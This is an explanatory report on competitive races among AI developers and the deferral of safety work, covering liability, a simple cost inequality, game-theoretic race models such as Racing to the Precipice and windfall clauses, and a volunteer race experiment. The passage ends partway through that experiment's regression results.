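# Racing among AI developers, leaving safety for later, and who pays for the harm

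## What a development race is, and what it means to leave safety for later

Companies that build artificial intelligence compete to reach new capabilities and new customers before their rivals do. Safety work takes time because a developer has to test a system, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and build filters and monitoring around it. A company that finishes all of this before release may fall behind one that does less. The alternative is to release first and repair faults as they appear. Many researchers and some of the companies worry that competition pushes the industry towards this. The questions are whether it does, how much late repair costs, and whether companies would choose differently if they had to pay for the harm their systems cause.

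Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, argued in an internal email that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. He wrote that it would therefore be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". The New York Times reported the email in spring 2023, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites it as a sign of how urgently companies view AI development.

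Competition at the time helps to explain the urgency. OpenAI, which Microsoft backs, had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million regular users. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a search engine built on the same technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Google was speeding up its own product reviews in the same months. Microsoft estimated that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year in advertising, according to *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023), a report from New York University's business school.

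Schillace's advice rests on two beliefs that can be checked separately: that being early brings a lasting advantage, and that the faults can be fixed later at a bearable cost. If both were true, the advice was sound from Microsoft's point of view, but neither belief concerns the people who run into a fault before it is fixed. One executive's email is not company policy, and the quoted words do not identify any safeguard that Microsoft skipped.

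### Races and deferral

A development race is competition in which being first to reach a capability or a market brings a large advantage. Competition often lacks this feature, as when the second bakery on a street takes most of the trade by selling better bread. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares a development race to a patent race and takes its definition from the economists Grossman and Shapiro, who in 1985 described competitions to develop a technology in which the first company to succeed gets the largest reward. In AI, the advantages of moving first include reputation, better access to data, hardware and skilled staff, and customers who would find it costly to switch. Managers of startups also feel pressure to survive because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, a young company that fails to gain ground on competitors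 may stall and lose its investors.

*The Role of Cooperation* also explains how a race can reduce safety. Suppose several companies are working on similar systems, and one spends less on responsible development. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut back too. Once all have cut back, their order may be much the same as at the start, but every company is investing less in safety than it would have liked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this outcome a collective action problem. In the extreme case, usually called a race to the bottom, the companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth it, even with all the first-mover advantages.

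These arguments are about incentives, and their conclusions depend on the conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as one of several sources of catastrophic risk, but it warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, because liability, coordination between developers and the commercial benefits of a reliable product can all change the outcome. Expert opinion does lean towards the worry that competition reduces safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in which participants can revise their answers after reading one another's comments. One expert commented that market forces will likely push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. OpenAI has also raised the concern. Its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration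 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Such statements show that the worry is common among people close to the industry, but they don't measure how much safety work anyone has skipped.

Deferral means releasing or training a system before finishing known safety work, with the intention of doing it later. A company that postpones a known safety test is deferring safety work, even if it has no idea what the test would find. Missing a fault despite careful testing does not count as deferral. A retrofit is a safeguard that a company adds after it has built or released the system.

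Snapchat came close to announcing that it was leaving safety for later when it introduced its chatbot My AI. The company told users that the bot was prone to making things up and that people could trick it into "saying just about anything". It asked them to "be aware of its many deficiencies and sorry in advance!" It also said it would store all conversations and might review them to improve the product. In *Sorry in Advance!*, a 2023 report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool and Hunt argue that fast deployment makes any resulting harm more widespread and harder to contain. Barrett and Hendrix likewise want companies to test mainly in the laboratory, and to keep monitoring after release so that they can withdraw a product if serious unexpected dangers arise.

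Software developers, however, ordinarily learn a good deal from seeing a product in use. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, quotes a signatory who states both sides fairly. Normally, the signatory says, you iterate, see what goes well or badly, and revise, but with today's AI there is a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Most of the disagreement about deferring safety is over which faults can be fixed after release. A chatbot's mistakes about film release dates plainly can be, but competent help with a biological weapon may well not be, since no later update undoes the help.

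### What a company can postpone

How much safety work a company can postpone depends on how it builds a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a neural network learns statistical patterns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting the next fragment of text. Barrett and Hendrix say that the data for a single network can run to hundreds of billions of pages. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers rate the model's answers for qualities such as accuracy and toxicity, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model. Most safety training happens at this stage. The developer also runs evaluations, which measure what the model can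 do, including things it should not do, and brings in testers who deliberately try to provoke harmful or unwanted output, a practice known as red-teaming. Finally, the company releases the model. It may keep the model on its own servers and let customers reach it through an app or a programming interface, with filters screening requests and answers. Or it may offer the model with open weights, meaning that it publishes the parameters so that anyone can copy, run and alter them.

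Some of this work is much easier to put off than the rest. A company has to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data before the expensive training run. If it skips this step, it must either repeat the run or work around what the model has learned. Post-training is easier to postpone, because a company can go back to the same pretrained model and train it further. Filters and monitoring are the easiest to add late, as long as the model stays on the company's own servers. After an open-weights release, the company can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies that other people already have.

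Testing is tempting to cut short because a company can run an evaluation the week after release as easily as the week before, at about the same price, and the product looks the same to customers either way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes companies responding to a rival's announcement with a release of their own, often cutting planned evaluations short to do so. When a company postpones a test until after release, the public is exposed in the meantime to any problems the test might have found, and the company loses the chance to decide against release.

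### Who bears the harm

When a company's decision harms people outside the company, that harm is an externality. Factory smoke is the textbook example. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write convincing fraudulent messages, the victims lose their savings, while the chatbot's developer may lose nothing. A manager who weighs only the company's own costs will leave out the victims' losses, even without any malice towards them.

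The law can move some of the loss back to the company, mainly through negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice and fell ill would have to show, for example, that the developer skipped a test that a careful developer would have run. Under strict liability, the injured person need not prove carelessness, but product liability law still requires them to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. Under either rule, companies pay for only part of the harm, because many victims never sue or cannot trace their loss to a particular system.

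### A decision rule

These ideas can be combined in one inequality. It is a simplification made for this report, and none of the works named above uses it in this form. It reduces the matter to a choice between a safe and an unsafe course of action, as research on races often does and as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does.

A company knows of safety work it could do before release. The work costs *c* and delays the product, so the company also gives up the early-release gain *b*, the money it would have earned by releasing sooner. Doing the safety work first therefore costs *c* + *b*.

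If the company defers, there is a probability *p* that the fault turns out to matter. In that case the company has to retrofit the safeguard, at *k* times the original cost, where *k* is the late-repair multiplier. The fault also does harm *h* to other people, and the company has to pay for a fraction λ of it, its liability share. The expected cost of deferral is *p*(*kc* + λ*h*), and the company defers when

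*p*(*kc* + λ*h*) < *c* + *b*.

Suppose *c* = 10, *p* = 0.2, *k* = 5, *h* = 500 and λ = 0.05. The late repair would cost 50 and the company's share of the harm would be 25, so with a one-in-five chance of paying both, deferral has an expected cost of 15. With no race, *b* is zero and safety first costs 10, so the company does the work before release. If a race raises *b* to 40, safety first costs 50 and the company defers, even though the fault and its victims are the same. Any *b* above 5 is enough to make the company defer.

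With *b* still at 40, the company will go back to doing the work first only if the expected cost of deferral rises above 50. Raising the liability share alone would require λ above 0.4, eight times its starting value, while raising the cost of repair alone would require *k* above 22.5. Smaller increases in both would also be enough.

| Situation | *b* | *k* | λ | Safety first costs | Deferral costs | Company's choice |
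|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 10 | 15 | Safety first |
| Race | 40 | 5 | 0.05 | 50 | 15 | Defer |
| Race, higher liability | 40 | 5 | 0.50 | 50 | 60 | Safety first |
| Race, costlier repair | 40 | 25 | 0.05 | 50 | 55 | Safety first |
| Race, both somewhat higher | 40 | 10 | 0.35 | 50 | 55 | Safety first |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real company. The following sections cover what is known about the true sizes of *b*, *k* and λ. The example shows why the three need to be considered together. Evidence that races are intense doesn't settle whether companies defer safety work, because a high enough *k* would deter them anyway. *k* can be very high where there is lock-in, meaning that changing an earlier choice has become much more expensive than making it differently would have been. Conversely, a company that expects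 cheap repairs and small legal bills might defer even for a very small gain.

The rule also shows how far the company's interest can differ from everyone else's. If we count all the harm, whoever suffers it, deferral in the example costs 110 (a fifth of 50 + 500). The company bears 15 of that, and the other 95 is the externality.

Making the company pay for everything (λ = 1) helps, but it does not always prevent deferral. If the race is fiercer and *b* is 120, a fully liable company still defers, because the expected loss of 110 is less than the gain of 130 (120 + 10). Whether that outcome is bad depends on what the 120 consists of. If it is the value of getting a useful product to people sooner, deferral may be the right choice for society as well. But if it is mostly revenue that would otherwise have gone to a rival, as it tends to be in a race, society gains little from the earlier date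 and takes on an expected loss of 110 to save 10 of safety work.

A company's assets also cap λ in practice. A company with assets of 100 can pay for at most a fifth of a harm of 500, whatever the court orders, and in the example a fifth is too little to change its decision. This is one reason *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers requiring frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophe. The insurers would then have their own money at risk and a motive to insist on minimum safeguards.

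The inequality assumes that the company can estimate *p* and *h*, which it often can't for a new kind of system, and that work before release is certain to remove the fault. It ignores customers who leave after an accident, or who would pay more for a product they trust; both would make putting safety first more attractive. Perhaps most seriously, it treats *b* as fixed, when *b* depends on what the other companies do. It is what a careful company loses by waiting if the others are rushing, or the lead that one company could gain by releasing early if they are all waiting. Each company has to guess what the others will do while they do the same, which makes this a problem for game theory.

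## What formal models of a race predict

Game theory deals with this mutual guessing by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A modeller specifies the players, what each can choose, and what each gets from every combination of choices, then calculates the equilibrium. Researchers use such models partly because data on the race itself are hard to get, as Han, Pereira and colleagues point out in *To regulate or not* (2019). A model can show that developers who all understand a danger may still race into it, and which assumptions lead to that result, but not how likely real companies are to do so.

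### One finish line and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends or disputes. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster.

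A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival succeeding. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5, which gives it almost a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 to the follower (a 60 percent chance of something it values at 0.5). So the follower undercuts, and the leader has to reduce its own safety to stay ahead. The undercutting ends when the leader is down to 0.2, because the follower would have to go below 0.1 to win,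 and that is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. With a gap of 0.4, the undercutting ends when the leader's safety level is 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When the gap is narrow, both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader instead of 0.2, and 0.5 to the follower instead of 0.1. But the leader can't take those precautions alone, because the follower would overtake it.

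Averaging over all possible gaps gives the overall chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these figures:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams add danger mainly because the best two are then likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, information can add danger too. A team that knows nothing has to choose a safety level that suits an average race, while a team that knows it is nearly level with a rival will cut safety much further. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a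 weak team rarely beats four others. With a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

Later work has qualified the finding on information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing for a dangerous military technology. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

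### Many rounds, and customers who notice

Han and colleagues replaced the single choice with a long series of rounds. In each round a firm can play safe, which costs it a little, or unsafe, which costs nothing and lets it advance *s* times as fast. Firms earn a small income in every round. The first to finish takes a large prize, and firms that tie split it. An unsafe firm risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and the risk grows with the share of rounds it has played unsafe. If someone catches a firm playing unsafe, it also earns nothing for that round.

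In this model, 100 firms meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, with occasional errors and experiments, rather than working out an equilibrium. Some firms always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others begin safe and then repeat their rival's previous move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds firms that begin unsafe and then repeat their rival's previous move, a strategy that earlier models often left out. The calculation shows which strategies become common in the long run.

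In the main example of a short race, the prize is 10,000, a safe firm needs 100 rounds, and *s* is 1.5. The prize is therefore worth 100 per round to a safe firm that wins alone and 150 to an unsafe one, which finishes sooner. The table gives each firm's average prize money per round, leaving out the small income and the cost of safety.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Safe firm facing an unsafe one | Unsafe firm facing a safe one | Both unsafe |
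|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

At a risk of 0.6, a firm earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the rival plays safe, and 30 instead of nothing if the rival plays unsafe. Both firms therefore end up with 30 when they could have had 50 by playing safe, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7, a firm facing a safe rival has no reason to switch to unsafe play, but unsafe play still spreads because a firm that is safe alone gets nothing.

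In general, unsafe play spreads when the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), and it leaves the firms worse off as a group when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* at 1.5, both conditions hold for risks between 0.33 and 0.78, which is the range of the dilemma. Above 0.78, firms turn to safety without a regulator. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads but also earns the group the most, so a regulation that forced both firms to play safe would reduce their earnings. At a risk of 0.2, for example, their earnings would fall from 60 to 50.

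That warning against blanket regulation depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average payoff of the firms in the race. Their results held when a setback also hit the other competitors, but they did not count harm to bystanders. At a risk of 0.2, each firm gains 10 per round by being unsafe. If each firm's unsafe play does more than 10 in expected harm per round to people outside the race, the rule is worth having.

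The results also depend a good deal on the assumption that a safe firm facing an unsafe one gets no prize, even when the unsafe firm suffers a setback and loses everything. If the safe firm collected the prize in that case, unsafe play would stop spreading at a risk of about 0.54 instead of 0.78 (with *s* still at 1.5), and the dilemma would cover less than half the range it did before. The safe firm could plausibly collect the prize after a rival's product recall, which leaves the market open to it, but not after a catastrophe that hits everyone.

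The predictions change more when the race is long. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to a firm's average earnings per round, so firms depend on what customers pay them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) says that when an unsafe firm is found out, customers reject its product over safety concerns, and a safe rival gets the whole market for that round. Safety therefore helps a firm win customers, at least when its rival is caught being unsafe.

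In Han and colleagues' model, the market is worth 4 per round and safety costs 1. Suppose unsafe firms are found out half the time and face a setback risk of 0.2. Two safe firms then earn 1 each, and two unsafe firms earn about 1.2 each. If only one firm is safe, it earns 1.8 and its unsafe rival earns about 0.96. Each firm therefore earns more by being safe, whatever the other does, but both earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. This is why Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in some long races, though they count only the firms' own payoffs.

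Exposure does little to deter unsafe firms in a short race. Losing a few rounds' income hardly matters to a firm chasing a prize worth 100 or more per round, and at a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe firms still dominate even if half of them are found out in every round. The argument that customers will punish carelessness is therefore much stronger for a company that depends on subscriptions than for one that expects a single breakthrough to decide the outcome. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team would choose complete safety if precautions did not slow it down at all, however much it minded losing.

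In Han and colleagues' model, every firm has the same number of possible opponents, unlike real companies. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed the firms in networks, where each competes only with those it has ties to. Giving every firm four neighbours on a regular grid changed almost nothing. But when a few firms had very many ties and most had few, unsafe play fell markedly at nearly all levels of risk and speed. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could concentrate on the few well-connected firms and influence the rest through them. The firms in these simulations do not differ in ability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers states that do, and finds that a lagging state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

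### Sharing the prize

If the danger comes from how much teams mind losing, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. Their main aim was to spread the benefits more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added this clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it also makes the race safer.

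The reason is that a firm that loses the race still gets some satisfaction from the donations, so winning matters less. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *d* measure how much a firm dislikes the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Firms then behave as if their enmity were

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

In the narrow race above, enmity was 0.5, the gap was 0.1, and the chance of disaster was 80 percent. If firms think fairly well of the chosen causes, with *d* at 0.2, a promise to give away five-sixths of the prize lowers the effective enmity to 0.1. That equals the gap, so the leader can now choose complete safety. The leader keeps only a sixth of the prize, but the value of its outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.83 because the risk of disaster is gone. The value of the follower's outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.75.

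Firms gain more from such a clause when the race is more dangerous. In an intermediate case, with two firms, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, firms that don't yet know who will lead would promise the entire prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should bind only once every competitor has signed, to prevent free-riding.

A windfall clause has obvious difficulties. A leader far enough ahead to take full safety precautions anyway gains nothing by signing. A winner with extreme profits might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts enforcing the clause, a problem O'Keefe and colleagues had already discussed. And because the clause applies only to extreme profits, it does nothing about everyday competition, such as the fight over search advertising between Microsoft and Google in 2023.

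### The number of rivals

Most of Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that fewer teams are safer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the worst number of players is two. In this model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe that hits every player. Whether this happens depends only on the least restrained player. A more careful player gives up strength without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all the players are equally reckless. The contest can have a single winner or divide the market among the players.

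In Polborn's worked example, where the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the lowest chance of catastrophe in equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (*N*² / (*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*) / (απ)].

Here *N* is the number of players, π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the stronger player. Suppose π is 0.1. If α is 3, a player 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players and 4.5 percent with five. If α is 30, that player wins 95 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two players and 32 percent with five.

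Even in the safest equilibrium, two players can run a 42 percent risk of catastrophe for a prize worth a tenth of what they stand to lose. There is always another equilibrium in which every player is completely reckless, since one player's restraint protects nobody if the others are reckless. Extra players reduce the risk because slightly relaxing safety is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as fatal to the player that causes it. This result holds only if winning is worth no more than the players would lose in a catastrophe.

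A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) came to the opposite conclusion with a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and the resulting AGI is more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a University of Chicago article (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

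Whether extra resources are dangerous also depends on the number of firms. More computing power or money per firm always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, it can also make the result safer, because firms spend part of it on safety. In that case, restricting computing power could backfire.

Theory therefore gives no general answer on whether to merge AI developers or split them up. Extra competitors narrow the leader's margin in Armstrong and colleagues' model, make a small advantage less useful in Polborn's, and shift a fixed pool of resources towards speed in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors. All three effects could be occurring in the industry at once, and nobody has measured which is strongest. The models are much more consistent about decisiveness, predicting that a race becomes more dangerous as a small lead becomes more valuable.

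### Waiting for safety to catch up

In the models so far, a firm gives up some speed for any safety it provides. Much safety research is different, because all developers can use a method once someone publishes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a safety threshold, which rises at a constant rate and could stand for the state of safety research or for how well institutions have prepared. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

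If the danger above the threshold is low, the firms race. If it is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold can advance together only as fast as safety improves. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

These boundaries depend on how fast safety advances. With the profit figures that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, and a constant disaster rate of 0.4 above the threshold, permanent pacing is impossible if safety advances at half the firms' top speed. At 70 percent of top speed, racing and pacing are both possible. At 90 percent, endless racing is impossible because firms give up very little growth by keeping to the threshold. Shared safety research can therefore change how firms behave as well as make their systems safer. But if the danger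 instead grows gradually with distance above the threshold, racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh take the rate of safety progress as given, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Neither model therefore shows whether competing firms would pay for enough shared safety research. There is reason to doubt that they would, since each firm would benefit from research the others paid for.

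The finding that greater danger encourages restraint also depends on pausing to reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause lets safety catch up, after which the danger is gone. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a variant in which the danger stays at the level it had reached when the firms stopped. Restraint then depends on how much the danger would grow if the firms went further, so a severe but constant risk doesn't stop them at all. Raising the danger by the same amount at every point in the race even prolongs it, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

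### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give the main reply to pessimistic readings of these models in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They list five things that make a developer more likely to cooperate on safety:

- It is confident that the others will cooperate too (high trust).
- It expects to do well if everyone cooperates (shared upside).
- It loses little if it is careful and the others are not (low exposure).
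- It gains little by being careless while the others are careful (low advantage).
- It expects to do badly if nobody is careful (shared downside).

In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, with a setback risk of 0.7, a firm that meets its rival once should play safe if it is at least 82 percent sure that the rival will too. If a safe firm facing an unsafe one had a payoff of 15 instead of zero, perhaps because some customers stayed loyal, it would need to be only 60 percent sure.

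At a risk of 0.6, however, no amount of trust is enough, because a firm facing a careful rival gets 60 by being careless and only 50 by being careful. Trust can work only if something reduces that advantage. If a fine, lost customers or a court award reduced the payoff from carelessness by 15, a firm that was 75 percent confident its rival would be careful would have enough reason to be careful too. Even full liability may not be enough, as the decision rule showed, because it addresses only the danger that a firm imposes on others, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts impatience and the contest for the prize as separate parts of the incentive to race.

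Some of the models also include a possible source of trust. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer course leads its rivals to slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment must be credible because a firm does not benefit from slowing down if its rival keeps racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would prefer to slow down together.

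Pacing can also depend on whether firms can see what their rivals are doing. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, but in their model, teams choose only once and can't reward restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's choices, and secrecy can undermine pacing. If a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if firms reveal their capabilities soon enough. The length of the delay doesn't change the outcome at other levels, since pacing always survives when the danger is high and always fails when it is low.

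## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The firms in a formal model follow the strategies the modeller gives them. But people may misjudge a danger, or ignore it because they hate losing, so researchers have also had people play simplified races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports the most controlled of these experiments. In it, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the short race from Han's earlier model into a game for pairs of online volunteers.

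### The volunteers' game

Each volunteer ran an imaginary company competing with one other company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

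These sums were small compared with the prize. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The average length was therefore nine rounds, and players could not know which round would be the last.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. A player who finished behind faced no risk and kept the round earnings.

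The figures below are each player's expected points in a race of exactly nine rounds in which neither player changes strategy. They are calculated from these rules, not from volunteers' results.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe player facing an unsafe one | Unsafe player facing a safe one | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

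Two safe players each get 59 points, 9 for the rounds and 50 for the tie. A lone unsafe player would get 121.6 points (9 × 2.4 + 100) if there were no risk, but at a maximum risk of 60 percent can expect 40 percent of that, or about 48.6.

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better reply to either choice, and two unsafe players have a slightly higher expected payoff than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the other, so two players can settle on Safe if they trust each other but may get stuck on Unsafe if they don't. At 60 percent, a player who had to choose once for the whole race should choose Safe only if at least 68 percent sure that the rival would do the same. At 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough.

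However, volunteers could change course during the race, which makes a little unsafe play very attractive. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that move raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 103, because the risk of a setback is still below 7 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han show that always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three levels once players can react to their rival.

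At 90 percent, the rules also oddly favor being slightly behind. A player facing a rival who always chooses Unsafe scores more when half a step behind (16.6 points in nine rounds) than when level (6.8), because a player who finishes behind can't suffer a setback. A real company in second place would still suffer if an accident frightened customers away from the whole industry.

### What the volunteers did

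Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected volunteers to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a volunteer's general attitude to risk, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, volunteers chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent, even though the payoffs give a much stronger reason for caution at the higher risk.

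The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in this group, at 64.0 percent, but the difference from each of the other groups was only just statistically significant. The risk level may not be the cause, because the researchers recruited the three groups in different months, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the risk level made no significant difference.

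Raising the volunteers' own potential losses had little visible effect on their behavior. This matters for liability, which is supposed to work by making carelessness more expensive for the company. But the volunteers were playing for a couple of pounds, and a company facing a ruinous court award might be more careful.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. In the table below, a positive coefficient means that Unsafe became more likely. The last column comes from a different type of regression, which allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play. The researchers had registered this regression in advance for the question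 about attitudes to risk.

| Before the choice | Full model | Full model without the first-round choice | Model with a level for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has just chosen Unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | not included | not included |
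| Player has just chosen Unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |

A player's choice is most strongly linked to the opponent's last move. If that move was Unsafe, the odds that the player chooses Unsafe are about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607), so a player who was otherwise equally likely to choose either option would choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time. But the coefficient falls by more than half, and just misses significance at the 5 percent level, when the model gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe from the start. However, retaliation can also raise a pair's level of Unsafe play, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

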